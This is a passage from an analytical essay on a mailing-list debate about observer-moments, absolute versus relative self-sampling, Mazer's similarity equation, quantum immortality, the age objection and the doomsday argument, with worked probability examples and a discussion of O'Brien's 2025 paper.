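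Mitra's argument about memory doesn't depend on the formula. Mazer included similarity in the theory so that experience would not jump between radically different observer-moments. Mitra asked whether anyone could tell if it did. He argued that people know their earlier experiences only through their present memories, which are part of the current observer-moment, so a theory only has to make observer-moments with inconsistent memories improbable.

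This is a good reply to anyone who takes the feeling of continuity as evidence of an actual flow. If Mazer became Bush for a minute and then went back to being Mazer, he would remember nothing unusual in either state. But the heaven and hell machine raises a question about the future that memory doesn't answer. Mitra can say that some later observer-moments will remember stepping into the machine, and how much measure each has. Mazer also wanted to know which of them he would experience, if there is such a fact.

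### Current and next moments

Standish accepted that absolute and relative measures could coexist, but he held that the ASSA and the RSSA are incompatible as rules of reasoning. In his version of the RSSA, only the first moment of a life is drawn from an absolute measure.

Mazer answered that the ASSA applies to the current observer-moment and the RSSA to the next one. An observer-moment of his and one of Standish's might have equal absolute probability, but given that he was Mazer now, he was far more likely to be Mazer next. He saw that this might sound like nonsense, since the next moment soon becomes the current one, but he noted that the available information changes too. In his analogy, a water molecule carries no record of the tanks it has passed through. Someone who ignores his current observer-moment and calculates the chance of each possible next one gets the absolute probabilities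 back. Mazer's system also has no special first moments, because water is neither created nor destroyed in it.

Standish was not persuaded, pointing out that the ASSA gives the next observer-moment x a probability of p(x), while the RSSA gives it the probability of x given the current observer-moment y. If z came before y, the ASSA still gives z some probability, but the RSSA gives it no chance of coming next. He concluded that the two assumptions "do not add up".

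The absolute and conditional probabilities differ because only the conditional one takes the current observer-moment into account. In the example with two tanks, the probability that a molecule will be in B next is 2/3 if its current location is unknown, and 1/5 if it is known to be in A. Mazer's rule is consistent, but under it the ASSA predicts little. People know what they are experiencing, so they will always use the conditional probability to predict their next experience. The absolute probability affects them only indirectly, through its influence on T, or when they ask why they are human in the first place.

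Stathis Papaioannou thought it didn't affect them at all. Suppose an observer's measure on Monday is a trillion times what it was on Sunday or will be on Tuesday. Papaioannou asked whether the observer would somehow be stuck in Monday, or time would slow down for him. Someone had told Papaioannou that the observer would be more likely to find himself alive on Monday, but he couldn't see what this meant when Monday lasts only 24 hours.

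Mazer can answer this with stationarity. If Monday's observer-moments receive water only from Sunday's and pass all of it on to Tuesday's, the three days must have equal measure. A trillionfold increase is possible only if the observer lingers in Monday, or if a great many other streams of experience join his that day and then leave. Stationarity also rules out the alternating minutes in Papaioannou's later example, unless the extra water has somewhere to come from and go to.

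### The similarity equation

Finney wanted to know how anyone could calculate the conditional probabilities in advance. He and others had suggestions for p(x), but he didn't see how to link copies into predecessors and successors when they might exist in the past, in the future, or in widely separated universes.

Standish proposed using the Born rule, which gives the probabilities of outcomes in quantum mechanics. One lets the state y evolve for a time t according to the laws of physics, then calculates how far the result overlaps with x. The expression Standish posted gives an amplitude, and the square of its magnitude is the probability. This method is definite, but it assumes the quantum laws, whereas Mazer hoped to derive the appearance of a physical universe from the probabilities.

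It also has an awkward consequence in a finite system. If the observer-moments form a complete set of mutually exclusive quantum states, the Born probabilities leading into each state sum to one, and so do those leading out. A distribution that gives every state the same absolute probability is then stationary, which brings back the rule of one structure, one vote.

Mazer offered a formula of his own on 12 June 2005:

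T(y,x) = S(y,x)p(x)

S(y,x) is the "intrinsic similarity" of the two observer-moments, which depends only on their descriptions. If two possible successors are equally similar to the present moment, the one with the higher absolute probability is more likely to come next. Mazer put this formula into what he took to be the stationarity condition for three observer-moments and cancelled a factor from each equation. The result, for every y, was:

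Σ_x S(y,x)p(x) = 1

In other words, multiplying the vector p by the matrix S gives a vector of ones. Mazer thought this might allow only one p for a given S, and that all the conditional probabilities would then follow. The objections and worked examples below are independent analysis and don't come from the list.

Mazer's equation makes the probabilities leading out of each observer-moment add up to one, so it differs from the stationarity condition, which concerns the probability flowing in. Suppose S is proportional to the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (2, 2). The equation gives A and B a probability of 1/2 each. The chance of staying in A is 3/4, and the chance of moving from B to A is 1/2. The two-step test then gives A a probability of 5/8 instead of 1/2.

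The two conditions agree if S is symmetric, meaning that x is as similar to y as y is to x. But the flow from y to x, p(y)S(y,x)p(x), then equals the flow from x to y, so experience would pass from remembering a kettle's click back to the moment before the click as often as the reverse. Nobody would notice, for the reason Mitra gave, but this conflicts with Standish's assumption that a predecessor can't come next. If S instead measured how well x remembers y, it would not be symmetric, and Mazer's equation would no longer guarantee stationarity.

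Even a symmetric S can give results that Mazer didn't want. In the following example, A and B are fairly similar, and C is unlike both. The last column comes from a plain page-ranking calculation, in which similarity alone sets the strength of the links.

| | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | p from Mazer's equation | p from page ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
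| B | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

For A, the sum of similarity times probability is 4 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.4 = 2.2, and the other two rows give the same total. Dividing the similarities by 2.2 makes each of these totals 1. The probabilities that A, B and C follow A are then 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11.

The least connected observer-moment gets the most measure, the opposite of what we would expect from the page-ranking analogy. Every row must reach the same total, and C gets little from its neighbours, so its own probability must make up the difference. Adding observer-moments that resemble A would therefore tend to lower A's probability, whereas Mazer expected later copies to reinforce an earlier moment.

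The same equation appears in the mathematics of biodiversity, with species in place of observer-moments. *A maximum entropy theorem with applications to the measurement of biodiversity* (2009) calls a solution a "weighting", which is unique if the matrix is invertible. *Diversity Enhancement via Magnitude* (2022) reports that the largest weights tend to lie near the boundary of a set of points in ordinary space when similarity falls off exponentially with distance. Experiences may not be arranged like points in space. But if white rabbits are isolated and lawful experiences lie close together, Mazer's equation may give the white rabbits more weight.

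A unique solution also may not consist of valid probabilities. Suppose the rows of S are proportional to (10, 9, 7), (9, 10, 9) and (7, 9, 10), so that the middle observer-moment closely resembles both of the others. The only solution that adds up to one is (1, −1, 1), which gives the middle moment a probability of minus one. If the similarity between the two outer moments is 8 instead of 7, the middle moment's probability is exactly zero. Three successive moments of one person's life might well resemble each other in either of these ways.

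One could instead let S fix only the ratios between the conditional probabilities. To get T(y,x), one would multiply each similarity by p(x) and divide by the total for y. This fits Mazer's 2004 description just as well, and the probabilities leading out of each moment automatically add up to one. Stationarity then has to determine p, but it allows too many solutions. If all the measure is on A, A is certain to come next, and all the measure stays on A. The same is true of B and C.

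The similarities in the table give seven stationary solutions. All the measure can be on any one moment, it can be split equally between any two, or the probabilities can be 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 as before. Mazer could rule out the first six by requiring every observer-moment to have some measure. But if the table's rows were (10, 9, 7), (9, 10, 9) and (7, 9, 10), no solution would meet that requirement.

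## Immortality, age and the doomsday argument

In Mazer's system, the conditional probabilities leading out of each observer-moment add up to one, so every observer-moment has a successor. In February 2004 he told Saibal Mitra that this rule came from quantum immortality, the claim that an observer always has a next experience because some branch or copy always survives. For example, if a quantum measurement determines whether a gun pointed at someone fires or jams, and every outcome happens in some branch, the person survives only where the gun jams. According to the argument, they should therefore expect it to jam.

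Mitra didn't believe this, so he rejected the rule. He thought quantum immortality arises only if one treats conditional probability as fundamental. If one derives conditional probability from the absolute measure, the probabilities of the possible successors needn't add up to one, and in a quantum suicide experiment they don't. Mazer's equations aren't evidence that experience never ends, since he assumed it when he set them up.

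### The age objection

Jacques Mallah argued against quantum immortality in 1998. He said that the total measure of all your copies falls by whatever your chance of survival appears to be, just as if someone had killed 50 of 100 copies of you. Finney (1998) disagreed in *Quantum Theory of Immortality*, at least for identical copies. In 2001 Mallah told Mazer that any measure gives a finite expected value for one's observed age, and concluded from this that there is no immortality.

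The conflict needs four premises:

1. Every observer-moment has a successor, so experience never ends.
2. Later moments keep the memories of earlier ones, so remembered age grows without limit.
3. The current observer-moment is typical of all those the observer will ever have.
4. We remember only a few decades.

If a life lasted a million years and every year had the same measure, the chance of being in the first hundred years would be one in 10,000. For an endless life, it would be zero. Nobody disputes the fourth premise, so one of the others must be rejected, and Mallah rejected the first.

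In September 2007, in Dai's thread on the absolute self-sampling assumption, Stathis Papaioannou pointed out that your measure keeps dropping with age as versions of you die. If it halves every 30 years, the average age is about 43 and fewer than one moment in a thousand is older than 300, yet there is no last moment. So a finite expected age is compatible with endless experience, contrary to what Mallah had concluded.

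Russell Standish replied that the two assumptions still give different predictions. Under the ASSA, you have a negligible chance of finding yourself older than about 120, while under the RSSA, experiencing being 200 isn't unusual. Papaioannou asked him to imagine that everyone lives for exactly 120 years and one minute, so that you are very unlikely to find yourself in the last minute but certain to reach it. Standish answered that under the ASSA you aren't guaranteed to experience that minute, because what you experience is a random draw. Papaioannou's example seems right if the draw applies only to the current moment, which is how Mazer used the ASSA.

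Mazer complained instead that, on Papaioannou's view, he would inevitably find himself in less and less typical moments, where assuming he was typical would mislead him more and more. He didn't mind that the last humans would draw the wrong conclusion from their place in history, because he expected to become his older self but not one of them. Papaioannou accepted the consequence because he regarded a self extended in time as a kind of illusion, though one he wanted to continue.

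### Three escapes from 2001

Mazer had offered Mallah several possible solutions in September 2001. The simplest was a "null observer-moment", or death, which any observer-moment has a small probability of becoming, though that probability could become large given enough time. This gives up immortality but keeps the idea that consciousness really flows from one moment to the next, which mattered more to Mazer. He believed some thought experiments made quantum immortality very plausible, but only to someone who already accepted this flow.

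The null moment doesn't fit the stationarity condition he wrote down in 2004. If death leads only to more death, it is like a tank with an inlet and no outlet. Its level can stay constant only if nothing flows in, so every observer-moment from which one might die must have zero absolute probability. If death instead leads back to life, it is only an interval between lives.

Mazer also suggested that the conditional probability might be above zero for every pair of observer-moments. Someone falling off a cliff has few likely successors who resemble him, so he might wake from a dream of falling as a completely different person in another region of the multiverse. His experience could then be infinite, even though he is always a finite organism with a finite memory.

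In Mazer's later formula, the chance of a successor is its similarity to the present moment multiplied by its absolute probability. Suppose, for illustration, that moments in which he survives the fall are a million times as similar to the present one as strangers' moments are, but strangers' moments have a billion times the total measure. A jump to a stranger's moment is then 1,000 times as likely as survival. On an ordinary day, his own successors might have as much measure as all the strangers' moments together, so he would be a million times as likely to continue as himself as to jump. If a moment lasts a second, he would still jump about every twelve days. He would never notice, because he would have the memories of whoever he became.

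Finally, Mazer suggested that young observer-moments have more measure than old ones. He based this on the Moscow and Washington case, where later copying makes an earlier moment more probable. He noted that he seemed to be living shortly before a possible technological singularity, after which indefinite survival might be quite natural. The first people to upload their minds to computers would have the most time to make copies of themselves, so their memories would spread most widely. Immortality might then take effect well before the last possible moment, because if the most probable observer-moments are those with good prospects of a long life, he is less likely to face the guillotine in the first place.

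But Mazer compared a young moment with each of its descendants separately, and the age objection concerns all of them together. If a moment passes its measure to 1,000 copies and they receive none from elsewhere, stationarity gives each copy a thousandth of the original measure, so together they have as much as the original had. In that case, being 30 is no more likely than being 300, however many copies there are.

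### Immortality with amnesia

By June 2005 Mazer had given up the premise that memories accumulate. In *Many Pasts?*, Mazer (2005) told Standish that anyone who believes both in immortality and in being fairly typical needs "immortality with amnesia". He had described two versions the day before. In one, experience becomes simpler as death approaches, then becomes more complex again as the life of a different person who remembers nothing of the first. In the other, advanced intelligences of the future periodically wipe most of their memories to find out what it was like to be human, and recover them when the human life ends.

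In the version with advanced intelligences, if each of them lived 1,000 years as itself for every 80 years as a human, and all years counted equally, only about 7% of their observer-moments would be human. Mazer's present experience would be typical only if they spent much more of their time as humans, or if human moments had extra weight. His earlier idea that more complex minds count for more would make human moments even less typical.

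Amnesia also means that no stream of experience begins at birth. In *Many Pasts?*, Standish (2005) had relied on births for the first draw of each life, but Mazer's tanks, whose levels stay constant, leave no room for a new stream to begin. That conclusion assumes there are no deaths. If new streams replaced old ones, absolute probabilities could stay constant despite mortality, just as a tank with a tap and a drain can stay level.

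Papaioannou (2005), also in *Many Pasts?*, quoted Mazer's two versions in full before raising his objection about the high-measure Monday. If God shuffled all the copies of an observer's moments and pulled one out, he argued, it would probably be a moment with high measure. But an observer lives through his moments in order, as a single continuous thread from birth to infinity, so he has only one such Monday. He also couldn't find out that its measure was high, because if he could tell copies of a moment apart, they wouldn't be the same observer-moment.

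In Mazer's system, differences in measure affect each molecule of water. In the earlier example, where tank A holds a third of the water, each molecule spends a third of its time there in the long run. Absolute probability is the long-run frequency of visits. If a Monday has a trillion times the measure of Sunday, the same stream of experience passes through that Monday a trillion times as often, mostly by routes that don't include that Sunday. Nobody remembers the other visits, so each Monday seems to be the only one.

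This answers Papaioannou only if experiences recur. His single thread from birth to infinity doesn't allow that, but in a stationary system of separate moments they must. If some of the water leaving a tank never came back, it would pile up elsewhere for ever, and a finite supply couldn't keep replacing it. So an observer who leaves a moment whose absolute probability is non-zero is certain to return to it eventually. Standish's rule that a predecessor can't come next doesn't prevent this, because the observer can return through any number of other moments.

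An observer whose memories only grow can't return to an earlier moment, so all of that observer's moments must have zero absolute probability. Once Mazer assumed stationarity and endless experience, his system required amnesia, which had previously been just one of several possible answers to the age objection.

It is less clear that this counts as immortality. Papaioannou held in 2007 that the right relation between memories is necessary and sufficient for a continuous stream of consciousness. On that view, somebody who turns into a stranger with no memory of his earlier life has died. For Mazer to say that this person survives, there must be an objective flow of experience that doesn't depend on memory. The water analogy assumes such a flow but leaves it unexplained.

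### Replayed lives

Mazer returned to the problem on 30 September 2007, after a list member writing as Marc raised the doomsday argument in Dai's thread. If humanity survives, most people will live in the future, so it is surprising to be born this early. Someone who treats their place among all human births as a random draw can be 95% confident that they are not in the first 5%, which would mean that the total number of births will be less than 20 times the number so far. Standish noted that the "disaster" need only be a fall in population, perhaps to a billion over the next couple of centuries.

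Mazer thought Bostrom's simulation argument offered a loophole in the doomsday argument. We may be living in a civilisation that spans the galaxy and runs detailed simulations of its own past. If many of its observer-moments belong to such simulations, ours could be typical even though we are badly mistaken about how many people have lived before us.

Mazer was more troubled by the same argument applied to a single life. It implies that a person of 40 can be 95% confident of dying before 800, which contradicts quantum immortality. To reconcile the two, he wanted immortal beings to keep having experiences in which they believe they have lived only a few decades. He compared this to reincarnation without a supernatural soul.

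Mazer's proposal, which he called "pretty farfetched", starts from the difficulty of merging two uploaded minds. A neural network's concept of a cat is spread over many connections and tied to memories from one particular life, so there is no simple way to match it with somebody else's. He suggested that mind B could absorb mind A by connecting the two networks more or less at random and then replaying A's entire history while B's network adapted to it. The two halves of a human brain learn to work together in a similar way. B would have to be passive during the replay and forget its own life, so its experience could be indistinguishable from A's original.

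If mind C later absorbs B in the same way, it has to replay B's history, including B's replay of A, so early lives are experienced repeatedly. Mazer thought the earliest uploads would have the most descendants, so the lives of people born within decades of the invention of uploading might make up a significant fraction of all observer-moments. Our lives would then be typical without implying that civilisation is about to end.

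The fraction depends on how long minds live between mergers. Suppose every mind starts with an 80-year human life, each merger joins two minds with equally long histories, and the merged mind lives another 80 years before the next merger. Each merger then roughly doubles both the human years and the later years in a mind's history, and the human share never falls below one half. With 1,000 years between mergers, it never falls below about 7%. Without replays, it would shrink towards zero. Replaying therefore keeps human experience from becoming negligible, but makes it the usual kind only if mergers are frequent.

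The proposal also works only if uploaded minds are conscious, there is no quicker way to merge them, and each replay adds measure to the experience. Mazer denied that a recording does this, so B would have to run A's network afresh on its original inputs. B also mustn't influence A, because that would change the history, whereas the halves of a brain constantly influence each other. Finally, an advanced intelligence's next moment would have to be an infant's first moment. Mazer's similarity function makes such a step improbable unless B's mind first fades gradually, much as in his other version of immortality with amnesia.

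### The costs of being mortal

Philosophers still disagree about quantum immortality. In *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, O'Brien (2025) divides those who accept the many-worlds interpretation into immortalists, such as Max Tegmark, and mortalists, such as Sean Carroll, David Papineau and David Wallace. Immortalists expect to survive a quantum suicide experiment. Mortalists think that the branches where they die count as much as any others, so they don't take the existence of other branches as a reason to expect survival. O'Brien considers only deaths that come without warning at the moment of branching.

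Papineau compares the mortalist premise, that a rational agent should consider all future branches, with the immortalist premise, that the agent should consider only those with living successors. O'Brien restricts the immortalist premise to benefits that come from personal experience, since an immortalist may still care about bereaved relatives. He compares the premise to asking what sort of home you could give a child. Futures in which you have no child are irrelevant to that question, so they don't get a low score.

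O'Brien argues that mortalists need an extra fact to support their position. They can say that each person was on one particular branch all along, which requires a fact about identity beyond the physical and psychological ones. Or they can say that it is objectively irrational to care only about branches where one survives, which requires a fact about values. If they accept neither, there is no fact of the matter about whether to expect survival. Adding such facts is a problem mainly for people like Carroll and Wallace, who want as little as possible in their theory besides the quantum state.

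Mazer's premises support the immortalist view. His conditional probabilities cover only successors who have experiences, so they add up to one however many branches contain only a corpse. Papineau calls this kind of step "premature renormalisation", because it gives the person beforehand the certainty that a survivor has afterwards. O'Brien replies that many-worlds has only branches of different weight, with no objective chances for the earlier person to get wrong.

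Mazer's reasons are quite different from O'Brien's. O'Brien's immortalist can rely on psychological continuity alone, because the survivor of a quantum suicide experiment remembers going into it. Mazer believed in a further fact about where experience flows, and he needed that fact to allow for survival with amnesia. So he accepted something like the extra fact about identity that O'Brien considers a drawback of being mortal.

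The age objection also applies to a story O'Brien tells in support of immortalism. In the story, fusion reactors turn out to create bubbles of vacuum that should destroy everyone within five minutes, yet the reactors have been running for over twenty years. The survivors conclude that many-worlds is true and gradually stop worrying. But if observer-moments count in proportion to the weight of their branches, almost all the observer-moments since the reactors started fall in the first few minutes. Someone reasoning as Mallah does would take twenty years of survival as strong evidence that the physics is wrong.

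Mazer could avoid that conclusion only by separating absolute probability from branch weight. Suppose a player and a spectator start with equal measure, and the player survives ten quantum shots, each with a 50% chance of killing him. The spectator beside him now has 1/1,024 of the original measure, because the rest went to branches where the player died. If the player's experience always continues as himself, he still has all of his original measure. Their measures then differ by a factor of 1,024, unless amnesia moves some of the player's measure to other lives.
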